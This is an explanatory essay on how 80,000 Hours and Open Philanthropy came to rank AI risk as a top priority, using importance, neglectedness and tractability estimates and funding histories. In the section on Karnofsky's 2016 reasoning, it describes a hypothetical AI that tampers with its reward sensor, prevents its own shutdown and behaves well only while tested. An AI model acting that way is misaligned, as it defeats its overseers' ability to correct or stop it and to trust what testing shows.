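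The neglectedness ratio is one divided by current resources. An extra dollar is an increase of one part in 10 million if people already spend $10 million on a problem, and one part in 10 billion if they already spend $10 billion.

### Scores that add up

Because problems differ so much, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the factors. These are some of the values:

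| Score | Scale: healthy years of life saved each year | Scale: cut in extinction risk | Neglectedness: annual spending | Solvability: share solved by doubling the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 8 | 1 million | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 12 | 100 million | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | – |
| 16 | – | 10% | – | – |

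The definition of solvability in terms of doubling came later than the rest. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that it replaced a qualitative score.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems' totals differ by at least four points, and treats a difference of three or less as a close call. Its scores suggest that working on some problems is 10,000 times more effective than working on others. Its staff don't believe the real differences are that large, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

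### Diminishing returns

The formula is true by definition because its terms cancel. But when people score tractability without looking at how much money a problem already receives, they assume that a 1% increase in resources solves about the same share of the problem at every level of spending. In other words, they assume that returns are logarithmic.

Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect this in fields that contain many separate problems. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. If people start with the easiest, the first $10 million solves ten problems, the next $100 million solves ten more, and the next $1 billion solves the last ten. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending therefore does the same amount of good.

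*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) expresses the same relationship as an equation. Total impact is importance × tractability × log(resources), so the impact of one more dollar is importance × tractability / resources. By this equation, the next dollar does 1,000 times as much good when a problem has received $10 million as when it has received $10 billion.

Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. AI safety benefited greatly from the approximation, but the field was near its beginning when effective altruists started to use the framework, so the approximation was at its least reliable.

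### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for Bostrom's estimate of future lives. A disease will kill 20 million people over the coming decades, and donors and governments have committed $10 billion to fighting it. A new technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and donors have committed only $10 million to preventing that. Extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, Bostrom's figure for a civilisation that stays on Earth. The expected loss is therefore 1% of 10^16, or 100 trillion lives. The risk from the technology is ten times less tractable than the disease.

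| | Disease | Future risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives at stake | 20 million | 100 trillion |
| Lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 200,000 | 1 trillion |
| Share solved by 1% more resources | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Cost of 1% more resources | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Lives saved by that 1% | 20,000 | 10 billion |
| Cost per life | $5,000 | $0.00001 |

The future risk scores 500 million times higher. Its scale is 5 million times greater and it is 1,000 times more neglected, though it is ten times less tractable.

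### Why AI risk did well

Effective altruists had reasons to rate AI risk similarly. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* begins with people alive this century. A 3% chance of extinction in a world of 10 billion means 300 million expected deaths, probably more than the diseases of poverty will cause over the same period. The article then adds that civilisation could last for millions of years, which makes the stakes millions of times higher. This reasoning sets no upper limit on the stakes, so anyone who decides that humanity could last ten times longer must multiply the scale of every extinction risk by ten, even though the danger itself is unchanged.

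Very few people were funding work on AI risk. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI had revenue of $1.24 million in 2014 and the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, not all of it for AI. Together, these amounts give a neglectedness score of about 9, compared with 2 for a problem that receives $10 billion a year. Musk's gift of $10 million was several times the two organisations' combined funding.

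80,000 Hours argued that people who give great weight to future generations should expect to find problems that are both important and neglected. If somebody cares about a group far more than society does, society has probably missed good opportunities to help that group.

Tractability was the factor most likely to count against AI, because nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe. But Cotton-Barratt had argued that tractability matters less than importance and neglectedness. In his model, it is the chance of eventual success divided by the logarithm of how many times as much work success would take. With a 50% chance of success after 100 times as much work, tractability is 0.5 / ln 100 ≈ 0.11. If the same chance takes a million times as much work, tractability is 0.5 / ln 1,000,000 ≈ 0.036, about a third as high.

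The argument applies only if the problem might turn out to be easy. Cotton-Barratt excluded perpetual motion machines, which are probably impossible, and travel to other stars, which is certain to be hard. It was reasonable to think AI safety might be easier than either, but the model can't show that it is. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that 80,000 Hours' scores in 2016 made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world.

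### The example with present people only

If only the eight billion people alive now count, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, four times as many as the disease will cause. Solving 1% of the problem saves 800,000 lives, so $100,000 saves 8,000, at $12.50 each. That is still 400 times better than spending on the disease, mostly because the risk receives so little money.

The result is much less secure than before, though. The next table shows the cost per life for present people if donors had already committed more money, or if the problem were harder:

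| Share solved by 1% more resources | $10 million committed | $100 million committed | $1 billion committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $12.50 | $125 | $1,250 |
| 0.001% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |

Fighting the disease, at $5,000 per life, is the better choice in three of the nine cases, and would be in more if the risk of extinction were below 1%. If future people are counted, reducing the extinction risk costs ten cents per life even in the table's worst case. A neglected extinction risk can rank ahead of the disease without counting future lives, but counting them keeps it ahead even if the other estimates are almost as unfavourable as they could be.

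80,000 Hours' published scale is closer to the calculation that counts only present people. It treats a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk as equivalent to saving a billion healthy years of life each year. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, such a cut saves 3.2 billion years of life (8 billion × 40 × 1%), not counting future people. So a risk can score very highly on this scale without Bostrom's figures. 80,000 Hours calls these exchange rates extremely uncertain and says its scales no longer fully match its thinking.

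### Are the factors really separate?

Estimates of the three factors can be combined to estimate how much good an extra dollar does. Dividing the question this way helps because it is easier to find out how much people spend on a problem, or to notice an absurd estimate of its scale, than to judge the value of a dollar directly. 80,000 Hours designed its version for work such as political advocacy and original research, where past results are of little help in predicting future ones.

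A more serious problem is that tractability can depend on how much people already spend. Doubling the money for a Covid vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to vaccinate billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a lot. In cases like this, returns increase at first, so very low funding is a reason to expect little from a small donation.

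80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase when a field is very small, but points out that early work also helps people learn whether a problem is solvable. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* reports that MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder instead replaced neglectedness in the formula with "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the value of more work and allows for constant or increasing returns.

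### Is a problem neglected for a good reason?

People may neglect a problem because they can't solve it. 80,000 Hours says that neglect is a good sign only when the reasons for it are bad, and gives ageing as a difficult case. Ageing contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists think prevention would be very hard.

GiveWell had some evidence that research on AI risk was partly held back by a lack of money. When the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for Musk's $10 million, it received more than 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million. The applications show that researchers wanted to do the work, though not that they would succeed. GiveWell also worried that early efforts might prove redundant if other people did the most important work later, once the risks were closer and easier to understand. It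 thought early work could still be worthwhile because a research field takes years to build.

### Where does a problem begin and end?

The scores also depend on how people define a problem. 80,000 Hours notes that malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. *ITN 201*, a Less Wrong essay on mistakes in these estimates, shows how a broader definition can also mislead.

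One example starts with a project to vaccinate 100 people, then adds 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone whom nobody can easily reach. The scale of the problem grows about 1,000 times, and its neglectedness hardly changes. Someone who assumes that tractability never varies by more than a factor of 100 will now rate the project at least ten times higher, although the next dollar still pays for the same vaccinations.

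Estimates for AI can go wrong in the same way if they count the whole future as what is at stake but only the budgets of specialist groups as the resources spent on the problem. The essay's author doubts that any amount of technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. If so, the scale should include only the part of the risk that this research can remove. In the worked example, if research could remove only a tenth of the risk, the cost per present life would rise from $12.50 to $125. With future lives included, the same correction would make no practical difference.

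### Causes and projects

Donors pay for projects, and projects within a single cause can differ as much as causes do. In his 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt showed estimates that the best health programmes in poor countries were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. He thought the value of a donation was roughly the product of how good the area, the method and the team were, so a bad project in a top-ranked cause may do less good than an excellent one in an ordinary cause.

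*ITN 201* recommends estimating the effects of particular projects directly where possible. Karnofsky had moved away from this approach in 2013, because he found that GiveWell's opinion of a project kept changing until its staff understood the surrounding field. Donors can combine the two approaches by using the framework to decide what to investigate and then judging the projects they find. The framework is less suited to deciding on its own between, say, a malaria charity and an AI research group.

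Cotton-Barratt also distinguished between how much the world should spend on a problem in total and where the next dollar should go. Climate change may deserve far more money in total than AI safety and still be a lower priority for the next donor. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a problem is unimportant.

### How spending on AI safety has changed the score

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe 2015 as a turning point for funding, because of Musk's gift and the founding of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy soon became the main grantmaker in the field and had granted a total of $330 million by 2023. That averages about $41 million a year over the eight years from 2016, or 18 times the combined budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute before Musk's gift. On 80,000 Hours' scale, Open Philanthropy's money alone lowers the neglectedness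 score from about 9 to about 7.

Total spending in 2025 and 2026 is harder to estimate, because much of the work now happens inside AI companies. Campos and Schiff describe how the companies' larger budgets and higher salaries drew talent away from universities and nonprofits. Some of the companies' work on product reliability also reduces the larger risks, and it is unclear how much of it to count. A total of $100 million a year would give a neglectedness score of 6, and $1 billion would give a score of 4. At $1 billion, an extra dollar would do about 1/450 as much good as in 2014 if nothing else had changed.

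Researchers can now study powerful AI systems that didn't exist in 2014, which probably makes the problem more tractable. But neglectedness is no longer as strong an argument for AI safety as it once was. In the worked example, raising the money already committed from $10 million to $1 billion increases the cost per life from $12.50 to $1,250 for somebody who counts only present people. For somebody who also counts future people, the cost is still only a tenth of a cent.

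Coefficient Giving now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago, and will fund a cause that isn't neglected if it is important enough.

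## Why did Open Philanthropy make AI risk a priority in 2016?

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, announced that it would place a larger "bet" on AI risk that year than on any of its other focus areas. It would mainly commit senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Few projects were ready for large grants. Karnofsky, who had explained in 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, gave the reasons in two posts.

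### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition. AI would count as transformative if it met any of these conditions:

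- It could do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, for about what people cost.
- It was itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

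This definition covers more than superintelligence. An AI that could only read papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough.

Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He wrote that without this belief, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority.

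He gave surveys of experts little weight, because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three AI researchers he knew through GiveWell and effective altruism. They were working with three other researchers on a list of the "core open problems" of AI, meaning important kinds of reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, or that any problem on it would take decades of trial and error to solve. Taken together, the researchers' estimates suggested a probability of 10% or more.

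Recent progress made this easier to believe. In an image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, contributed to both results and to better speech recognition. Karnofsky thought that this method, with perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope, might be enough for transformative AI.

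He also explained why this was not the Pascal's mugging he had objected to for years. His 10% came from an investigation that could have turned out differently, and he gave lower probabilities to other developments that might sound about as likely. For example, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

The 10% covers only the probability that transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky gave no figure for the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. He also admitted that outsiders could hardly check his estimate, since it depended on undocumented conversations with people he trusted.

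### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Karnofsky expected AI to do far more good than harm, but he considered its risks important because misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe. An authoritarian government or a terrorist group might misuse AI, for example. In an accident, a capable system would pursue a goal its designers had not intended.

He illustrated accidents with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. A system playing an Atari game gets its reward from the score, so it learns to play well. A more capable system, acting in the real world, might learn that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then prevent anyone from switching it off. It might behave well in every test and tamper with the sensor only once it had learned enough about the world.

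Karnofsky's impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. But he couldn't think of any other development as likely to transform the world within 20 years with such a large gap between its best and worst outcomes. He thought these two features more than made up for discounting the stakes by 90%. Unemployment and inequality caused by AI were a lower priority, because they would probably develop gradually and were less neglected.

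On neglectedness, Karnofsky distinguished research on AI's risks from AI research as a whole, which was large and growing. Only a few organisations specialised in the risks. Most of them had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning. The only other large private funder he knew of was Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI. He acknowledged that the AI companies might eventually do all the useful work themselves.

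Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI could easily be more than a century away, and he had assumed that any technical work done in 2016 would be irrelevant by then. The 20-year estimate weakened this argument. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that there were problems worth working on whenever transformative AI arrived, such as designing systems that don't tamper with their own rewards. Even if that work proved useless, it would train people who could be useful later.

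That last argument is persuasive, but it would apply to almost any young field, so the case for AI in particular depended on importance and neglectedness. Karnofsky himself claimed only "reasonable" tractability, which he thought was enough given the other two.

He listed several ways the decision could be wrong, including that publicity about the risks might lead to premature regulation, and that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be an echo chamber. To test the echo chamber worry, Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI researchers and students outside its circle, and 25 of these conversations had taken place by the time he wrote. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected. But this was a weak test, because a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not thought about the risks for long.

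### What changed Karnofsky's mind

That September, Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's long essay *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had first heard the case for AI risk in 2007 and found it fascinating, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that an important subject would have experts, and inferred that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. His distinction between tools and agents was a guess at what those counterarguments were.

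After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He came to think that most of their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the question and were either uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious.

The largest change came with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though more carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The critics' arguments did not persuade Karnofsky, and none that he saw relied on his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

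He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought about the subject more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. This was good evidence against his earlier inference, but weaker evidence that the risk was large, because no established field had studied the question and confirmed anyone's answer.

Machine learning also undermined his technical objection. He had expected that tools would be easier to build than agents, and that people would be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions. But reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build, and deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect.

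His opinion of effective altruists had improved too. He had once thought they made extraordinary claims on thin evidence, but he found that staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute usually argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, not tiny ones. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy, and acknowledged that his changing social circle had influenced him, though he thought only slightly. He had also read about the history of philanthropy and found more successes than he expected among long-term projects based mainly on reasoning.

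In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he used to distrust simple arguments that had surprising conclusions and no obvious flaw. He had come to think people should take them seriously until somebody found a flaw.

### How much depended on future generations?

Bostrom's "astronomical waste" paper fits that description, but Karnofsky had known about it for years and had used it as an example of the thin reasoning he distrusted. His stated reasons for changing his mind about AI concerned experts, technology and the people making the case, not a new view of how much future people matter.

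The main text of the post announcing the decision doesn't mention future generations. It comes closest when it says that misuse of AI could have "long-lasting or even permanent effects on the world as a whole". The far future was still an implicit consideration, because Open Philanthropy's definition of a global catastrophic risk included damage to humanity's very long-term trajectory.

We can roughly estimate the expected loss of life, counting only people alive at the time. If transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it did, a 1% chance of killing everyone (an invented figure), the expected loss among the world's 7.4 billion people would be 0.1 × 0.01 × 7.4 billion = 7.4 million lives. With Karnofsky's more cautious 1% chance of arrival, it would be 740,000. Those are large numbers for a problem that so few people were working on, but Karnofsky did not estimate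 how much of the risk an extra dollar would remove.

### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy never gave all its money to the cause it ranked highest. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined a "worldview" as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each worldview the donor finds highly plausible.

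His main example compared preventing malaria with improving chickens' lives. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that a dollar spent on campaigns against cages would spare 200 hens. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, at one cent each. Somebody who values a hen's year as much as a human's should therefore think the campaigns 10,000 times better than the charity, and somebody who values it a hundredth as much should still think them 100 times better. Somebody who gives hens no weight should think the campaigns worthless. Allocating money by a single expected-value calculation would almost certainly send all of it to one cause, and the choice would depend on how much a hen's year is worth relative to a human's, which nobody knows how to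 measure.

Part of Karnofsky's case for splitting the money was that extra funding does less and less good. Suppose a donor has ten equal sums to divide among ten worldviews. One sum does 5 units of good if it goes to the best worldview and 1 unit if it goes to any other, and giving all ten sums to one worldview only doubles the good done. Putting everything into the best worldview then achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units, while giving each worldview one sum achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units.

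The same arithmetic favours concentration once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. If it is 1,000 times as good, concentration yields 2,000 units and diversification yields 1,009. People who believe the stakes are astronomical think the far future's advantage is much larger than that. Karnofsky accepted that diminishing returns would not outweigh a difference of several orders of magnitude, but he was so unsure of such calculations that he considered the plausible worldviews roughly comparable.

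He had another argument that doesn't require comparing them. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will give some to everybody's most important causes. In his example, the rich person then achieves half as much by their own values, while everybody else gains a great deal. The approach also had practical benefits, such as having experienced staff in several fields if the organisation later changed its mind. Karnofsky didn't recommend it to somebody giving $100,000 a year, who is unlikely to run into diminishing returns.

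### The 2018 update

*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, January 2018) described how the organisation might divide its money into "buckets" and judge the grants in each by a different standard. A longtermist bucket would fund whatever most improved civilisation's long-run prospects. Near-termist buckets would fund work aimed at benefits that people could in principle observe within about 50 years, with one version counting only humans and another including animals.

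Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of all available money for longtermist work. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky thought it would be hard to trust somebody who spent everything on speculative projects and nothing on plainly helping the poor, and other board members feared that without such giving they might deceive themselves. These were forecasts, and Good Ventures would make the final decision.

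By this time the far future had an explicit place in the budget, though Karnofsky was still unsure about the ethics. He was intuitively inclined not to give great weight to happy people who would otherwise never exist. But he thought there was a more than 10% chance that he would eventually consider preventing extinction at least a trillion times as valuable as it would be if only present lives counted. If he had compared all causes in a single calculation, a 10% chance of a trillionfold difference would have multiplied the value of preventing extinction by 100 billion, enough to outweigh every other cause. Dividing the budget into buckets let him act on this possibility without committing all the money to it.

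He also wanted to honour deals that supporters of the different worldviews might have made in advance. For example, longtermists and near-termists might have agreed that longtermist work would get more money if the risk of permanent collapse turned out to be high, and less if it was low. Karnofsky thought such "fairness agreements" favoured longtermist work, partly because transformative AI would make the present an unusually good time to affect the long run.

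Open Philanthropy put AI in the longtermist bucket, but some of the work might have qualified for a near-termist one. An AI catastrophe in the 2030s would fall well within the near-termists' 50 years, and Karnofsky wrote that the benefits to the current generation alone could justify reducing a large enough global catastrophic risk. The buckets therefore don't show how much of the support for AI work depended on concern for future people.

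### The priority today

Open Philanthropy later divided its leadership along similar lines. Alexander Berger became co-chief executive and led the work on verifiable benefits within our lifetimes, while Karnofsky focused on the very long-run future. Karnofsky left in April 2024. He has since joined Amodei's company, Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

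Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives its growing work with other donors as the main reason, since many people had thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing. The organisation still divides its resources among several worldviews.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, describes its AI work with much more urgency than it did in 2016. Karnofsky argued then that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within two decades. *Navigating Transformative AI* now says there is a "strong possibility" that AI will soon outperform people in nearly all cognitive domains, and warns of dangers to human civilisation from misuse, loss of control and drastic social change. It makes this case without mentioning how many people might live in the far future.

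Berger, now the sole chief executive, at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. The organisation also still funds other causes. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that it and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028.

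## How did 80,000 Hours come to rank AI risk as the leading problem?

80,000 Hours put AI at the top of its list of problems in 2016, the year Open Philanthropy made AI a priority for grants. The organisation gives free careers advice, mostly to young graduates who want to do good, through articles, a podcast, a job board and individual calls. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) counted 834,310 visitors to its website between January and November, up from 4,266 in 2011. Its newsletter had 88,000 subscribers, more than the newsletters of all the movement's other organisations combined. Anyone who came across effective altruism while looking for careers advice was likely to see the list of problems early.

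### From earning to give to direct work

The early enthusiasm for earning to give is clear from an essay in the *EA Handbook*, in which MacAskill tells readers to "Go Work on Wall Street" rather than take a job at a charity.

By about 2015 the staff thought the movement lacked skilled people more than money. Their article on this persuaded one lawyer, who was giving away most of his income, to leave his firm and work for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Of the 32 career changes that staff rated most valuable in 2015 and 2016, 16 were into effective altruist organisations and only five followed the older advice to earn to give. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, the website still held up Sam Bankman-Fried as a good example of earning to give until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

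The new emphasis probably helped AI's ranking. The staff pointed out that bed nets are a good use of donations because distributing them takes few extra skilled people. AI safety, by contrast, had a shortage of researchers and few projects ready for large grants.

### How AI rose up the list

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* gives an early version of the list, from about 2014. Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the ranking as it stood in January 2026.

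| Problem | Place in about 2014 | Importance, tractability, uncrowdedness (out of 5) | Place in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Third, as one of several global catastrophic risks | 4, 2, 5 (for the whole group) | First (loss of control) and second (extreme concentration of power) |
| Pandemics | Third, in the same group | As above | Third |
| Nuclear war | Third, in the same group | As above | Fifth, as conflict between great powers |
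| Factory farming | Fifth | 2, 4, 4 | Sixth |
| Global health | Sixth | 2, 5, 3 | Eighth |
| Climate change | Ninth, as research on geoengineering | 2, 3, 4 | Ninth |

In the early list, AI was one example of a risk from new technology, and the staff called their concern about such risks "an unusual view we take seriously". Promoting effective altruism shared first place with research on how to choose between causes, with scores of 5, 4 and 5. The staff admitted they might be biased, since this was their own line of work. They assigned all the scores by intuition and warned readers not to make much of the order.

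80,000 Hours also showed how its ranking would change for people with other values. Someone who gave future generations less weight might put promoting effective altruism first, followed by factory farming, global health, research on which causes to prioritise, and immigration reform. Global catastrophic risks, including AI, would drop out of the top five.

In 2015 the staff identified technical AI safety as one of the movement's most serious talent shortages and published a guide to careers in it. The next year they wrote nine new problem profiles and scored each problem on the logarithmic scale, where a difference of two points means a factor of ten. Effective Altruism Concepts records that AI ranked first of ten problems and health in the developing world last. The gap between them was more than a thousandfold, or over six points in total score.

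Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* gives AI's 2018 scores as 15 out of 16 for scale, 7 out of 10 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. Sadoff, a Harvard student planning a career in global health, objected that on these scores, doubling the work on AI safety would reduce the risk by only 1%. But 1% of a 10% risk is one chance in a thousand, and removing that chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people would save eight million lives in expectation. Sadoff also complained that 80,000 Hours hadn't explained where the 10% came from, and that objection is harder to answer.

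Later changes mostly affected the problems below AI. In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved factory farming up among its top problems and moved climate change down to the same group as global health. In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), the staff said they were confident that their list was not quite right. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added the risk of someone using AI to seize power and removed "meta" problems. Neither of the causes that shared first place in about 2014 is on the 2026 list.

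The staff consult outsiders about these decisions. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes their policy of regularly surveying experts in each field and "generalist advisors who share our values". Advisers who share the staff's values can catch factual mistakes, but they are less likely to question the values behind the ranking.

### The probabilities

80,000 Hours set out its general case for reducing existential risk in an article from about 2017, which the staff later updated. They began with natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and cited Ord's estimate that together they have at most a 1 in 300 chance of causing extinction in a century. They thought it hard to put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war below 0.3%.

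For AI, they used a survey of 350 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would be able to do all work tasks better than people by the end of the century. If this happened, respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 5%. Multiplying the two gives 3.75%, or about 4%.

This method is rough because it combines the typical answers to two different questions, and because the dates researchers gave depended heavily on the wording. The staff thought that people who build AI might underestimate its dangers, and that people who study existential risk might overestimate them. When Hilton (2022) wrote a longer profile of the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the organisation's estimate of the risk over the next hundred years had risen to around 10%. Hilton based this figure on other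 people's estimates and allowed that the true risk might be as low as 0.5% or well above 50%.

The general article also gives Ord's estimates for particular risks and approximate annual spending on each, which allow a comparison. The last two columns convert these figures into points on the organisation's scale:

| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next century | Annual spending | Scale | Neglectedness |
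|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | $10 million | 16 | 8 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | $1 billion | 15 | 4 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | $1–10 billion | 12 | 2–4 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Over $300 billion | 12 | 0 |

AI scores five points higher than engineered pandemics, and four of those points come from neglectedness. If spending on AI safety rose to $100 million a year and nothing else changed, the lead would shrink to three points, which the organisation treats as a close call. AI's lead over nuclear war and climate change is much larger.

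### Where future generations come in

The staff argued that reducing existential risk was plausibly the top priority even for people who care only about the present generation. They guessed that $100 billion could lower the risk this century by one percentage point. With ten billion people alive, that would save 100 million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. At the time, GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a life for about $7,500.

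Greg Lewis's more detailed estimate was about $300,000 per life, which would make bed nets 40 times better. The staff thought he had set the risk too low, and said they wouldn't be surprised if the next billion dollars saved lives for under $100 each. Nobody had measured how much spending reduces the risk, so estimates that count only present people can't settle which is the better use of money. The staff wrote that the main reason to protect civilisation was the benefit to future generations. Once those generations count, reducing existential risk would be the better use of money even on Lewis's figure.

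The comparison with factory farming depends even more directly on the future. On the EA Forum, OmariZi asked why AI ranked so far above factory farming when the two had similar ratings. 80,000 Hours replied that the problems were about equally neglected and solvable, but that AI's scale was 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because of existential risk and other very long-term effects. Its staff put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe at about 10%, and estimated that ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by between 0.01% and 0.1%. They measured factory farming by its effect on the whole future, so someone who counted only the tens of billions of animals farmed each year might well rank the problems differently.

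The current profile of AI has a different emphasis. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI may come to match people at most economically valuable mental work within the next decade.
2. Companies can copy software, so they might soon run anything from thousands to hundreds of millions of AI workers, and use some of them to improve AI itself.
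3. A century of progress might then take only a decade, which would leave society little time to adapt.
4. People could lose control of these systems, or a small group could use them to take power permanently. Either could be an existential catastrophe.
5. Only a few thousand people are working on the most important of these dangers.

A reader could accept all five of these steps out of fear for people alive today, without holding any view about future generations. Such a view does matter to the staff's conclusion that AI is more pressing than everything else, because a permanent loss of control is worse than an ordinary disaster in large part because of the harm to people not yet born.

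*The world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours' guide for beginners, describes how the organisation's founders moved from poverty in rich countries to global health, then considered factory farming, and then learned from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute about the importance of future generations. The guide then presents work on pandemics and AI as ways to help those generations. In this account, the far-future argument came before the choice of AI.

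### How many people did it influence?

Readers did not simply copy the ranking. In late 2016 the staff asked people who had changed their career plans which problems they meant to work on, and 415 answered. They could choose more than one. 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* reports these results:

| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Economic empowerment in poor countries | 37% |
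| Health in poor countries | 36% |
| Climate change | 32% |
| AI risk | 26% |
| Factory farming | 19% |
| Biosecurity | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons | 5% |

In 2016, 80,000 Hours also persuaded 115 people to take Giving What We Can's donation pledge, and it expected about 60% of its pledgers' donations to go to global poverty.

80,000 Hours had a greater effect on AI through the people it advised individually. In 2017 the staff stopped giving workshops and returned to one-to-one coaching for people who seemed likely to enter its preferred careers. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) names technical AI safety as the largest focus of that year's work. By the organisation's own count, over 15 people were by then at graduate school aiming to do such research because of its influence. 80,000 Hours now says on its careers page that it has helped more than 1,000 people move into work on AI risk.

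80,000 Hours counts a change of plan when someone reports that its advice caused it. These reports are weak evidence of its influence, because people may be generous to an adviser or forget their other influences, and those who changed nothing have little reason to reply. The review for 2016 includes a philosophy student who moved from international development to AI safety. The staff wrote that the wider movement had persuaded him to switch, and that their clearest contribution was an article on becoming a data scientist.

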